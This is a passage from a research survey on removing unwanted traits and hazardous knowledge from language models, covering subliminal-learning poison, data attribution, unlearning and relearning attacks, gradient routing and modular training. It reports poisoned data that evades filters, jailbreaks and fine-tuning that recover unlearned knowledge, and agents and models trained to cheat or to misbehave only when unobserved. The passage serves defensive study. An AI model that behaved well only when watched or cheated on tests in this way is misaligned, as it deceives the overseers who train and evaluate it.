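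In Cloud and colleagues' experiments, a trait passed from teacher to student only if both started from the same base model. Tang, Anand and Paulo summarize the theory in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026). If both models began with the same weights, training the student on the teacher's outputs moves its weights toward the teacher's. This can happen whatever the outputs are about. Later experiments mostly support the idea that a shared starting point matters. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), a Qwen model trained on numbers from an OLMo model that favored cats chose cats 1.2% of the time, down from 2.0%. *Beyond Owls* (2026) found that a student could get better at counting letters by training on a skilled teacher's answers to unrelated instructions, but a student from a different base model did not improve.

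Tang and colleagues tested small models that differed in their starting weights, training data, size or architecture, and still found some transfer in every case. It was usually much weaker than when teacher and student came from the same model. Among students whose preference rose above that of every comparison model, the median rise was 35 percentage points for same-model pairs and 0.8 points for pairs that differed in both their starting weights and the order of their training data.

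Researchers disagree about how fragile the effect is. Nief and colleagues found that it depended on the wording of the prompt and disappeared when they fine-tuned all the weights instead of a small add-on. Tang and colleagues did find transfer when they fine-tuned all the weights, though in a much smaller model.

The harmful examples may not form a distinct group that a developer can delete. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones that matched only how often it used each number. In one family of small models, this preserved between 40% and 92% of the effect. No single list of numbers would look suspicious. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) describes an earlier finding that the effect depends mainly on a few positions where teachers with different traits would predict different tokens. Leaving those positions out of training mostly removes the effect,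 but a developer who doesn't know the trait would have trouble finding them.

Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Transfer*, showed that similar poison can pass between model families and that none of 11 defenses that filter or rewrite the data, including spectral signatures, reliably stopped it. The poison's strength depended on the percentage of poisoned examples rather than their number, unlike the backdoors that Souly and colleagues studied. Diluting suspect data with clean data may therefore help against this poison but do little against those backdoors.

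The poison does leave a trace in the dataset as a whole. Jürß and Liò (2026), in *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer*, converted each answer into numbers that represent its meaning, subtracted the numbers for clean models' answers to the same prompts, and averaged the differences. They then looked for the words closest to the result. This method scored 0.83 at identifying the topic of the hidden bias when they had a clean copy of the teacher, and 0.46 when they didn't know which model the teacher was, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A developer could use it to reject a whole dataset, but not to find which examples to remove. Jürß and Liò tested only datasets in which every example came from a biased teacher.

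### Scoring examples by their effect on the model

Developers can also estimate how much each training example contributes to an unwanted trait. The standard tool, an *influence function*, uses the model's gradients (which show how small changes to the weights would affect its outputs) to predict how the trait would change if an example counted slightly more in training. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) measures the trait as a direction in the model's latent activations, such as one that represents "evil". The fastest version of the method checks how far an example's activations point in that direction. It scored 1,000 examples in 57 seconds, compared with 1,161 for an ordinary influence function.

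In *Concept Influence*, removing the highest-scoring examples made models less "evil" when half of the training data was deliberately harmful. The paper also covers a real collection of conversations that slightly increased a model's harmful outputs. Training on only the 5% of this data that the fast method rated safest produced a model with the same general ability as one trained on all of it, but a much lower "evil" score.

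Deleting only the worst examples may not achieve much if the rest are also harmful. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (Paulo, Jaburi et al., 2026) fine-tuned a model on about 6,000 pieces of bad career advice, after which 45% of its answers to unrelated questions were misaligned. Removing the most influential 20% of examples only reduced this to 40%. The most influential examples also differed between models, so influence scores from one model worked less well for another.

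The best evidence on harmful data that nobody had labeled comes from Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (Xiao and Aranguri, 2026). It examines OLMo 2, a public model trained on pairs of answers, one marked as better than the other. This training unintentionally led the model to comply with some harmful requests that it had previously refused, but only if the request included a formatting instruction such as a word limit.

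Xiao and Aranguri took 150 such requests and subtracted the latent activations for the old refusals from those for the new harmful answers. They used the average difference as a direction for the bad behavior. For each training pair, they then subtracted the activations for the worse answer from those for the better one, and ranked the pairs by how closely the result matched that direction. Many of the top pairs favored a harmful answer over a refusal. Removing the top 30,000 of 378,000 pairs and retraining reduced the behavior by 63% without lowering scores on tests of mathematics or instruction following. Reversing the labels on the top pairs reduced it by 78%. Scoring all the data cost about $30, while having a language model judge each pair cost $500.

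Other habits are harder to trace. In *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, Rosser and Lee scored fine-tuning data for a newer OLMo model with several methods, including influence functions and a language model judge. For most behaviors, removing the top-scoring examples worked no better than removing random ones. For instance, fewer than 0.2% of the documents contained both "valid" and either "feeling" or "concern", but removing 10% of the data did not make the model say "Your feelings are valid" any less often. Training on coding problems alone produced most of the same habits. Rosser and Lee suspect that the model had already learned them and that almost any fine-tuning as an assistant brings them out. The main exception was refusal, which may help explain why Xiao and Aranguri had more success.

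All these scores require the developer to name the trait or have examples of it. Xiao and Aranguri also tried a method that needs neither. They compared how the model's answers to random user prompts had changed with what random training pairs taught, and grouped similar changes together. One group showed that the model had become more willing to comply with harmful requests. But that group mixed different kinds of request, and Xiao and Aranguri do not claim that the method would have found the formatting flaw on its own.

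## Unlearning: removing knowledge after training

Filtering only helps before a model is trained. If someone notices a dangerous subject afterwards, the developer has to repeat pretraining or change the finished model. *Unlearning* changes the finished model so that it loses some particular knowledge or behavior and otherwise stays the same.

The developer collects a *forget set*, with examples of what the model should lose, and a *retain set*, with examples of what it should keep. Most methods then fine-tune the model to make this sum as small as possible:

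total loss = forget loss + α × retain loss

The forget loss shrinks as the model gets worse at the forget set, or as its latent activations on that text become more scrambled. The retain loss grows when the model changes on the retain set. A larger α protects more of the model's other abilities but usually weakens the forgetting.

Unlearning requires the developer to know about as much in advance as filtering does. Its value against unforeseen failures depends mainly on whether unlearning the examples in the forget set also removes parts of the subject that those examples don't cover.

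### Gradient ascent and RMU

Ordinary training lowers −log *p*(*x*), where *p*(*x*) is the probability the model gives to a text *x*. *Gradient ascent* reverses this for the forget set by using log *p*(*x*) as the forget loss, so each step makes the text less likely. But log *p*(*x*) has no lowest value, so training can keep reducing it, and damaging the weights, long after the model has stopped producing the text. Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025) explain in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* that the reversed steps also disrupt unrelated knowledge and can make the model collapse.

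The retain loss limits this damage. A later method, *negative preference optimization* (NPO), limits it further by using a different forget loss:

(2/β) × log(1 + (*p*(*x*)/*p*₀(*x*))^β)

Here *p*₀(*x*) is the original model's probability for the text and β is a positive constant. At the start, NPO lowers the text's probability exactly as strongly as gradient ascent does. Once the text has become much less likely than it was, the loss flattens out near zero and NPO stops lowering the probability.

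*Representation misdirection for unlearning* (RMU) works on the latent activations instead of the output. It comes from *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), which also introduced the biosecurity test that O'Brien and colleagues used on their filtered models. Let *h*(*t*) be the activations at one chosen layer when the model reads token *t*, and let *h*₀(*t*) be the original model's activations at the same point. RMU averages these two quantities over the tokens in each set:

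forget loss = ‖*h*(*t*) − *c* · *u*‖²

retain loss = ‖*h*(*t*) − *h*₀(*t*)‖²

The vector *u* is a random direction fixed throughout training, and *c* sets how far along it the activations should go. On dangerous text, the activations grow very large and point in a meaningless direction, so later layers can't use them. On other text, they stay roughly the same. RMU changes the weights in only three layers.

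The researchers used RMU on Zephyr-7B, a model with 7 billion weights, to remove knowledge of biological weapons and cyberattacks. Its score on WMDP-Bio fell from 63.7% to 31.2%, not far above guessing, while its score on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, fell only from 58.1% to 57.1%. They also attacked a larger model, before and after unlearning, with an optimizer that searches for jailbreaks. On two test prompts, the optimizer broke the original model in under 50 steps but got only gibberish from the unlearned model after 2,500. This was a small test, and people later extracted dangerous information from RMU models with handwritten jailbreaks.

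### Facts left off the list

In *Confess What You Know*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) directly tested whether forgetting spreads to unlisted facts. They taught a model ten facts about each of 20 fictional authors, then used gradient ascent on only five facts per author. The model also knew facts about other fictional authors, who were not targets. The table gives the average probability the model assigned to the correct answers.

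| Facts | Before unlearning | After 60 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Listed facts about the target authors | 0.995 | 0.312 |
| Omitted facts about the same authors | 0.996 | 0.624 |
| Facts about other authors | 0.995 | 0.658 |

The omitted facts faded hardly more than facts about unrelated people. The reason is how much the facts' gradients overlap. A small step to unlearn a listed fact changes the loss on another fact by roughly η × (*g*₁ · *g*₂), where η is the step size and *g*₁ and *g*₂ are the two facts' gradients. If the gradients are at right angles, the product is zero and the step barely affects the other fact. In this experiment, the gradients for the listed facts overlapped no more with those for omitted facts about the same author than with those for facts about unrelated people.

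A cautious developer might respond by listing everything the model could know. Kim and colleagues added five facts per author to the list that the model had never learned. The listed facts it did know became only slightly less likely, at 0.292, but the figure for other authors fell from 0.658 to 0.412. The model had nothing to erase for the extra facts, so the training steps damaged its general knowledge instead. Kim and colleagues propose repeatedly asking the model what it knows about a person and unlearning the answers it gives consistently. A developer would then only have to name the person, but anything missing from the model's answers would stay off the list.

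A fact can also survive unlearning because the model can infer it from other facts. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) compared two forget sets of 236 examples each, one of which included supporting facts that lead to the target facts. All five unlearning methods produced more forgetting when the supporting facts were included. For one of them, a version of NPO, the forgetting score rose from 0.716 to 0.883, while the score for nearby knowledge fell from 0.924 to 0.891.

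The evidence on RMU is more encouraging. The researchers had withheld 122 biology questions from WMDP as too sensitive to publish. After unlearning, Zephyr-7B did about as badly on these as on the public questions. This is a fairly easy form of the test, since the withheld questions came from the same project and covered the same subject. The effect did not spread to chemical weapons, for which the researchers did no unlearning, and the model's chemistry score stayed at 45.8%.

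Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, also found that RMU did better than gradient ascent with a retain loss when the forget set covered related material but not necessarily the tested facts. This is probably because RMU teaches the model to scramble its activations whenever a text looks like the forbidden subject, which affects both listed and unlisted facts. Barez and colleagues cite a follow-up analysis that attributes much of RMU's effect to this disruption rather than to removal. If so, an attacker who switches off the scrambling may recover the whole subject at once.

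### Hidden or gone

If an unlearned model's score recovers after fine-tuning on the forgotten material, the knowledge may still have been there, or the fine-tuning may have taught it again. Deeb and Roger avoid this ambiguity by using facts that share almost no information, such as the years of unrelated events. Knowing when a treaty was signed, for example, doesn't help anyone guess the date of an earthquake.

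To test whether unlearning removes knowledge from a model's weights, researchers can unlearn a set of facts, then split them at random into a retraining set and a test set. They fine-tune the unlearned model on the retraining set and measure its accuracy on the test set. Since the retraining facts give no clue to the test facts, any large recovery in accuracy must come from knowledge that was still in the weights.

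Suppose a model gets 80% of the test facts right before unlearning and 30% after it, and retraining on the other facts brings it back to 70%. Retraining recovered 40 of the 50 lost points, so four fifths of the knowledge that seemed lost was still in the model. The remaining 10 points may be gone, or this attack may not have been strong enough to recover them.

Deeb and Roger report a slightly different number, the *recovery rate*, which is the unlearned model's accuracy after retraining divided by the original model's accuracy after the same retraining. If retraining left the original model at 80%, the recovery rate in the example would be 70/80, or 87.5%. With four options per question, a model that knew nothing would still have a recovery rate of about 31% from guessing.

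The real experiments used Llama 3, with 8 billion weights, and tested RMU, gradient ascent with a retain loss, and training on wrong answers. After unlearning, the model was retrained on 628 facts and tested on 157 others. For knowledge from pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% with every method, as long as unlearning had done little harm to other knowledge. Even when RMU was applied to historical dates so strongly that accuracy on the retained material fell to 25%, retraining brought back much of the model's knowledge of the dates.

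The one exception was a set of random birthdays that Deeb and Roger had fine-tuned into the model. After gradient ascent or training on wrong answers, the recovery rate was below 35%, close to guessing. Knowledge from recent fine-tuning may therefore be much easier to remove than knowledge from pretraining. This is only one dataset, but it is a reason for caution about experiments that plant facts by fine-tuning, as Kim and colleagues did, and about many experiments with planted flaws.

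They also checked the test on a model in which they knew the facts were only hidden. They taught it birthdays by training the first half of its layers, then froze those layers and did the unlearning in the second half, so the birthdays had to still be there. Retraining raised accuracy on the test birthdays from 35% to 83%. The test could still miss knowledge if an unlearning method hid each fact in a different part of the network. It also doesn't suit skills such as programming, which can't easily be split into pieces that share no information.

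### Making relearning harder

Relearning can take very little data. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) used NPO to lower Zephyr-7B's accuracy on WMDP-Bio to 26%. Fine-tuning on 60 samples from the forget set raised it to 63%, almost exactly the original model's score. With the paper's added protection, accuracy after the same attack was 36%. This test is less strict than Deeb and Roger's because the samples may have taught the model some of the answers. *Not All Change Is Damage* (2026) reports another addition that reduced relearning for four unlearning methods, including when the later fine-tuning was harmless, although more samples of the target material still restored more of the knowledge.

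In *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) report one of the strongest results so far on Deeb and Roger's test. They found that a model's activations on the forget set varied mostly along a few *dominant* directions, and that ordinary unlearning changed the activations mainly along these. Retraining then often reversed more than 90% of that change, while changes along the many *minor* directions lasted longer.

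Their explanation treats the network as approximately linear. The share of a change that retraining reverses is then about

1 − exp(−*k*σ²*T*)

where σ² is the variance along the direction, *T* is the number of retraining steps and *k* is a constant. If *k*σ²*T* is 3 for a dominant direction, retraining reverses 95% of the change. For a direction with a hundredth of the variance, the same number of steps reverses only 3%. A dominant direction is shared by many facts, so retraining on any of them tends to restore it.

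Xiao and colleagues therefore remove the dominant directions from the activations before calculating the unlearning loss, a technique they call minor component unlearning (MCU). MCU worked best when combined with two earlier methods. MLP Breaking pushes the outputs of the layers thought to store facts away from their original values, and CIR removes dominant directions from each weight update. The original model scored 64.0% on the biology questions and 57.6% on the cybersecurity questions.

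| Method | Biology after unlearning | Biology after retraining | Cybersecurity after unlearning | Cybersecurity after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 26.7% | 49.8% | 28.7% | 54.6% |
| MLP Breaking | 29.9% | 58.8% | 27.3% | 55.8% |
| MLP Breaking + CIR | 22.1% | 29.7% | 20.2% | 37.2% |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU | 22.8% | 26.4% | 25.9% | 31.6% |

With all three techniques, retraining recovered about 9% of the lost accuracy in biology and 18% in cybersecurity, compared with 62% and 90% with RMU. The combination also kept the model's MMLU score within a point of the original 65.1%, while RMU lowered it to 45.5% in the biology experiment and 52.8% in the cybersecurity one. CIR accounted for most of the improvement, and adding MCU to plain RMU made little difference.

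This is a large advance on the methods of 2024, but it doesn't show that unlearning also removes facts missing from the forget set. Xiao and colleagues included the test facts in that set, as Deeb and Roger's design requires, so the result shows only that listed facts stay forgotten after retraining on other listed facts. Xiao's team also didn't test jailbreaks, or an attacker with as much data as O'Brien and colleagues used against their filtered models. Another option is to train a fresh model on the unlearned model's answers, in the hope that hidden knowledge doesn't transfer.

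### Losing too much

Unlearning that removes unlisted dangerous knowledge can also remove useful knowledge. RMU reduced Zephyr-7B's score on ordinary virology questions from 52.4% to 25.9%, about the same as guessing, and its computer security score from 65.0% to 45.0%. Its college biology score fell much less, from 68.1% to 63.2%. The retain set was general text from Wikipedia, so it did little to protect knowledge of virology. The researchers had collected biology papers to use as a retain set, but RMU worked better when the retain set was very different from the forget set, because similar text could teach the model what it was supposed to forget.

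Barez and colleagues argue that better methods won't fully remove this conflict, because much dangerous knowledge is also useful. A security engineer and a criminal both want to know how software can be broken into. A model that no longer understands a type of vulnerability might fail to recognize it and so introduce it into code it writes. As with filtering, a capable model might also reconstruct what was removed, for example by working out an attack from basic programming knowledge. Barez and colleagues consider unlearning most suitable for privacy, where a developer can identify the exact records to delete, and doubt that it can reliably correct a model's values.

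Barez and colleagues also suggest a use closer to unforeseen failures, though they report no experiment. A model that knows how its developer trains and evaluates it could use that knowledge to behave well only when its behavior affects its training. Unlearning this knowledge might prevent such deception before anyone has seen it. Developers would have to guess correctly which knowledge the deception depends on.

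### Unlearning a behavior

Developers can put examples of misbehavior in the forget set instead of facts. In *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, He, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested this on models they had trained to cheat. When a multiple-choice question came with a hint pointing to a wrong answer, such as a claim that an MIT researcher had chosen E, the models usually followed it. The *exploit rate* is the share of questions for which a model gives the correct answer without the hint but the hinted wrong answer with it.

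They compared gradient ascent on examples of cheating to supervised fine-tuning on hinted questions paired with sound reasoning and the right answer. They also tested PEARL, their own reinforcement learning method. PEARL cuts off the model's past cheating answers partway through, has the model finish them, and rewards the model for ending with the right answer.

| Model and treatment | Exploit rate | Correct answers with the hint |
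|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, trained to cheat | 70.3% | 14.0% |
| After gradient ascent | 44.7% | 31.8% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 5.9% | 51.1% |
| After PEARL | 2.0% | 55.4% |
| Qwen3-4B, trained to cheat | 71.9% | 9.7% |
| After gradient ascent | 0.6% | 0.7% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 3.9% | 45.6% |
| After PEARL | 1.6% | 48.1% |

On GPT-OSS-20B, gradient ascent left the exploit rate well above the model's 26.1% rate before it was trained to cheat. On Qwen3-4B it nearly eliminated cheating, but the model also stopped giving correct answers to questions with hints. By exploit rate alone, this would have looked like the best fix in the table. Gradient ascent pushes a model away from the bad answer without showing it what to do instead, which probably explains why the other two methods did so much better.

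Low exploit rates didn't always last. After training on 2,000 more examples of cheating, the version of GPT-OSS-20B repaired with supervised fine-tuning had an exploit rate of 35.5%, and the version repaired with PEARL had a rate of 21.8%. Even training on 6,000 unrelated reasoning examples raised the rate from 5.9% to 11.1% for the fine-tuned version and from 2.0% to 4.1% for the PEARL version.

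He et al. explicitly assume that someone has already identified the behavior. Gradient ascent and supervised fine-tuning both used examples of the hints, and PEARL also needs samples of the misbehavior and a way to score it. Some researchers try to avoid this requirement by planting a backdoor themselves and unlearning it, to see whether unknown backdoors weaken too.

A second experiment in the same study required less knowledge of the behavior. He and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20B on insecure code, after which 29.5% of its answers to unrelated questions were misaligned. Gradient ascent on the insecure code reduced this to 4.3%. Supervised fine-tuning on 500 general safety examples did about as well, reducing it to 3.8%. Gradient ascent on the misaligned answers did not help, leaving the rate at 32.1%. A developer who suspected a dataset could try unlearning it without knowing what the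 model had learned from it, but they would have to suspect the right one.

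## Building models from which a capability can be removed

Unlearning is hard partly because ordinary training spreads knowledge of a subject across weights that the model also uses for other things. A developer can prepare for removal by training the model so that this knowledge ends up in a part of the network they can later delete. They can also copy only the behavior they want into a new model. Both approaches belong to a broader proposal to build models that have only the abilities they need.

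### Limiting a model to its job

*Deep Forgetting & Unlearning for Safely-Scoped LLMs* (Casper, 2023) argues that AI systems in high-stakes settings should know only what their intended application requires. The paper calls this *scoping*. The argument applies to unforeseen failures because the developer doesn't have to predict what will go wrong. For example, a customer service model that can't write code can't be made to write malicious code by a backdoor, a jailbreak or a flaw that nobody has imagined.

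A developer can limit a model's abilities by blacklisting or whitelisting. Blacklisting, which Casper calls active scoping, means removing specific unwanted abilities, as subject filters and unlearning do. Whitelisting, or passive scoping, means naming the wanted abilities and trying to leave the model unable to do anything else. Only whitelisting can cover unknown flaws, at least in principle, because an ability that nobody thought of is on neither list.

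Scoping can limit the damage from an unknown flaw, but even a perfect whitelist wouldn't remove flaws that need only the permitted abilities. The fraud detector that Goldwasser and colleagues describe fails by calling a fraudulent return honest, and it must be able to call returns honest to do its job. A coding agent needs much the same skills to plant a security hole as to repair one.

Whitelists are also hard to apply to language models. Casper cites evidence that fine-tuning a model on an approved task changes it only superficially and erases few of the abilities it gained in pretraining. Pretraining only on approved text should work better, but the model may be too weak to be useful. Most experiments have therefore used blacklists, and some try to remove more than what the developer listed.

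### Gradient routing

In ordinary training, every example can change every weight. In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) instead control which parts of the network each example can change. To remove a model's knowledge of a subject, they add new neurons to some of its layers and train it from scratch. When the model trains on text labeled as being about the subject, they slow or reverse learning in the original neurons of those layers, so the new ones do most of the learning. After training, they delete the new neurons and briefly fine-tune the model on other text to repair the damage.

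The researchers tested gradient routing on a model with 28 million weights, trained on children's stories. They tried to remove what the model learned from stories that mentioned forests, trees or woodlands, which made up about a fifth of the data. When all of these stories were labeled, filtering them out of the training data was harder to undo than gradient routing. When only some were labeled, gradient routing removed more of the subject than filtering did, even after the researchers fine-tuned the model on 64 forest stories. However, performance on other stories fell as more data was routed.

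Filtering out labeled examples seems simpler than gradient routing, but it leaves every unlabeled example in the training data. Cloud and colleagues think gradient routing deals with many of these through *absorption*. The labeled examples teach the new neurons features that are useful across the whole subject. Those neurons are also active when the model reads an unlabeled example, so they help predict it. This reduces the model's error on that example, so training changes the rest of the network less.

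Results from a comparison method support this explanation. The method used one module for labeled forest stories and another for everything else, so unlabeled forest stories never passed through the forest module. Deleting that module removed the subject only when every forest story had a label.

Absorption can also extend to words that the researchers did not route. In a model with 700 million weights, Cloud and colleagues routed only 20 tokens related to virology, such as "virus" and "genome". Deleting the reserved neurons initially damaged the model's predictions more on general text than on biology papers. The researchers then trained the model on general text to repair the damage, and retrained it on two biology examples. Its loss was still 0.182 higher than the original model's on the biology papers, compared with 0.032 higher on general text. Excluding the 20 routed tokens from the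 calculation reduced the biology figure only to 0.171.

In another experiment, Cloud and colleagues applied the method to an agent that moved around a small grid containing a good target and a bad one. They could see which target it reached in only some episodes, and the agent could tell which targets they could see. Ordinary reward training taught it to avoid the bad target when observed and to go to a nearby bad target when unobserved. The researchers then gave the agent a separate module for each target and used the observed episodes to route learning between the modules. With only the good module in use, the agent preferred the good target even when unobserved. With 5% of episodes observed, this method did about as well as other methods did with six times as many.

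This resembles an unforeseen failure more than removing a subject does, because the agent misbehaves in exactly the cases that nobody observes. But it is a toy problem, and the researchers knew that the bad target existed. The method also requires the agent to behave sensibly after losing a module, and more complex systems may not.

### Selective gradient masking

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a stricter version, called selective gradient masking, in work from the Anthropic Fellows Program. It has six steps:

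1. Reserve a small part of every layer for the subject. In the largest model they tested, this was 64 of 4,096 neurons and one of 32 attention heads, the units that move information between tokens.
2. Sort the training text into examples that clearly belong to the subject, examples that clearly don't, and everything else.
3. When training on text that clearly belongs, run the whole network but change only the reserved weights.
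4. When training on text that clearly doesn't belong, switch the reserved part off, so that the rest of the network learns to work without it.
5. When training on everything else, run and change the whole network as usual.
6. After training, set the reserved weights to zero.

Any unlabeled examples of the subject enter training at step 5, where they could change any weight. To measure how much the kept weights learn from them, Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 64 million weights on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the subject to remove. They left 20% of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, unlabeled. After deletion, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model whose training data included only 965,000 Spanish tokens, less than 1% of the unlabeled amount. If a filter had missed the same text, all 144 million tokens would have stayed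 in the training data.

This leakage stayed between 0.5% and 2% when up to 40% of the Spanish text was unlabeled, and was higher in smaller models. The researchers also found that, without masking, new Spanish text would mostly change the reserved weights, as absorption predicts. If leakage keeps falling in larger models, the method could tolerate labeling errors that would make a filter useless. But Spanish is much easier to separate from English than dangerous biology is from the rest of biology.

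In a more realistic test, Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 254 million weights on English Wikipedia and tried to remove its knowledge of biology. An automatic classifier supplied the labels. They compared their method with a weak filter, which removed only biology articles, and a strict filter, which also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and environmental science. The table shows how much less computation an ordinary model would need to perform equally well on each kind of text, so a higher number means a greater loss of ability.

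| Method | Biology | Medicine, chemistry and environment | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 95% | 7% | −10% |
| Strict filter | 96% | 67% | −15% |
| Selective gradient masking | 99% | 38% | 5% |

The numbers are negative because the filtered models used the saved computation to train on additional general text. Selective gradient masking removed the most biology knowledge and kept more knowledge of neighboring subjects than the strict filter did, but it made training on general knowledge slightly less efficient.

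Selective gradient masking also made relearning about as slow as filtering did. Fine-tuning a model until it predicted biology as well as an unfiltered one took 13 million tokens of biology after RMU, 85 million after the weak filter, and 92 million after either the strict filter or selective gradient masking. Some of the removal may still be shallow. When Shilov and colleagues compared models with equal general knowledge, the masked model relearned biology faster at first than the weakly filtered one, before the two converged. All of these results are for small models and measure how well the models predict text, which may not match their ability to do anything dangerous.

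Absorption greatly reduces the need to find every example of a subject, but someone still has to think of the subject and label some examples of it. If nobody labels any cybersecurity text, for example, the reserved weights are not especially likely to absorb it. They would probably also fail to absorb a hidden backdoor unless its training examples resembled the labeled text.

### Removable modules in larger models

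*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026) extends the idea to several subjects and to models with up to 5 billion weights. Each layer has a large core module and a small extra module for each sensitive subject. Training on text about a sensitive subject always updates that subject's module but only sometimes updates the core. The core also sometimes trains with a random extra module switched on, so that it works with or without the extra modules. A developer can then switch the virology module on for a vaccine laboratory and off for everyone else.

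A model with 800 million weights had removable modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a programming language. Switching off a module worked about as well as filtering its subject out of the training data, including after fine-tuning on about half a million tokens, though a more determined attacker could use far more. When only part of the sensitive text was labelled, the modules removed the subjects much better than filtering did. As models grew from 50 million to 5 billion weights, removal became stronger, as it does with filtering, and the retained abilities stayed close to those of an ordinary model. The single training run also used a fifth of the compute needed to train five filtered models.

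These methods require planning before pretraining. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, 2026) instead tries to add removable parts to a finished model. It uses mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer contains many small networks, called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token. The researchers find the experts that the model uses much more for hazardous text than for general text, copy them, and weaken the originals. Training on hazardous text then changes only the copies, while training on general text changes the original experts with the copies switched off. Finally, the researchers delete the copies and use RMU to suppress any hazardous capability that remains.

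On Qwen3.5, a model with 35 billion weights, deleting the copies cut the WMDP-Bio score from 80.8% to 32.4% and the MMLU score by 2.9 points. But the finished version scored 5.2 points lower on MMLU than the original model. After fine-tuning on 250 million tokens of ordinary instructions, it scored 42.8% on WMDP-Bio, while the score of a model treated only with RMU had returned to 78.3%.

That comparison doesn't show how well the public version would resist an outsider's fine-tuning, because Jin and colleagues kept the copied experts attached during fine-tuning and removed them afterwards. The copies could absorb whatever the model relearned about biology, but someone who downloads the public version doesn't have them. Results also varied by model. On Intern-S2, deleting the copies only reduced the score from 79.4% to 64.3%. RMU reduced it to 29.6%, but fine-tuning raised it to 55.0%, so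 a lot of the knowledge had probably stayed in the original weights.

### Copying a model into a fresh one

*Distillation* trains a student model to match a teacher model's predictions, and companies already use it to make cheaper models. Casper suggests it as a form of whitelisting. If the student starts from random weights and copies the teacher only on approved tasks, it has no direct way to learn behavior it never sees. However, some traits can pass to the student through unrelated outputs, especially when the two models share starting weights. This effect is called subliminal learning.

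*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) shows that a model's starting weights can affect how quickly it regains a removed capability. The researchers trained a model with 100 million weights on equal amounts of English and Korean, and another only on English. They then trained two students to match the English-only model's predictions on both languages. One student started as the bilingual model and the other from random weights. Both ended up behaving almost exactly like the English-only model. But when the researchers fine-tuned them on Korean, the formerly bilingual student relearned it much faster, while the other learned it about as slowly as the English-only model.

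A real developer wouldn't have a clean model to copy, so Lee and colleagues used unlearning to approximate one. They suppressed Korean in the bilingual model with three different methods, then distilled each result into a student with random weights. The students relearned Korean much more slowly than their teachers, in some cases almost as slowly as a model trained without Korean. The researchers found similar effects when they removed multiplication and division but kept addition and subtraction. Distillation helped less when the unlearning method worked poorly.

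Training a student from scratch is expensive, so they also tried damaging the unlearned model and repairing it. The damaged weights are

(1 − α) × unlearned weights + α × β × random noise

where α sets how much of the old model to discard and β sets the strength of the noise. With α at 0 nothing changes, and with α and β both at 1 the student starts from scratch. The damaged model then learns to match the undamaged one until it recovers at least 95% of its performance on the wanted tasks, or until the training data runs out. A larger α makes relearning slower but requires more repair. At the strongest setting, the result resisted relearning as well as a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, for 60% to 80% of the computation. Only 0.01% of the pretraining data needed labels.

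The method worked less well on Gemma 2, a model with 2 billion weights. Lee and colleagues shrank every weight by a quarter, added no noise, and tested seven kinds of relearning attack on biology and cybersecurity knowledge. Distillation made the knowledge harder to recover but lowered the MMLU score by an average of 4.88%, and some other methods offered a similar trade-off. The researchers suspect they repaired the model too little, since they used only 0.015% as much text as its original pretraining did.

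These experiments did not test Casper's whitelist. The students learned from broad text, and the researchers relied on unlearning to keep a named ability out of the teacher's predictions. A student could have copied any other unwanted behavior that the teacher showed on that text.

### Do useful models need broad abilities?

A whitelist suits a fraud detector better than a chatbot, whose users expect help with tasks that nobody listed. Casper accepts that many systems need broad abilities and claims only that they shouldn't be able to do everything. Filtering and unlearning remove some useful knowledge, and the modules that Roland and colleagues built avoid part of that loss by letting trusted users keep access to the sensitive subjects. But in their test on realistic data, there was only 1% as much text for those subjects as for the core, and every user still got everything in the core.

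Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that developers should treat control over a model's capabilities as a separate goal from alignment, the effort to make models follow human intentions and values. Alignment depends on context, since an explanation that suits a classroom may be dangerous elsewhere, and attackers exploit this by presenting harmful requests as educational. Capability control would set limits that apply in every context, such as never giving detailed instructions for making a human pathogen more lethal.

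One objection is that a fully aligned model would refuse such requests anyway. Siddiqui and colleagues reply that a refusal that depends on context fails when someone successfully fakes the context. This is a good reason for hard limits on known bad behavior, but someone still has to decide what the limits forbid.

Another objection is that knowledge in large models is too interconnected to remove cleanly. Siddiqui and colleagues accept that perfect removal is difficult, but answer that making an ability hard to recover still stops most realistic attackers. They recommend combining data filters, changes to the weights, and checks on the deployed system. The amount of protection depends on how much harder recovery becomes. In the Wikipedia experiment, undoing selective gradient masking required an amount of biology text equal to only about 2.5% of the text the model saw in training.

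## Constraining and editing the weights

Filtering, unlearning and removable modules all require developers to name the subject they want to target. Developers who can't name the problem can still limit how the weights change during training or edit them afterwards. Some of these methods need no examples of the flaw, but each depends on an assumption about how the weights store it.

### Penalties during training

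Let *L*(θ) be the ordinary training loss of a model with weights θ. *Weight decay* adds a cost for large weights, so training minimizes

*L*(θ) + λ‖θ‖²

where ‖θ‖² is the sum of the squared weights and λ sets the strength of the penalty. A distance penalty adds a cost for moving away from θ₀, the weights of a trusted starting model:

*L*(θ) + λ‖θ − θ₀‖²

*Sharpness-aware minimization* favors weights that still work after a small disturbance:

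minimize over θ the largest value of *L*(θ + ε) with ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ

Here ε is a change to the weights and ρ is its maximum size. At each step, the training program shifts the weights slightly in the direction that raises the loss most steeply, calculates the gradient there, and uses it to update the original weights.

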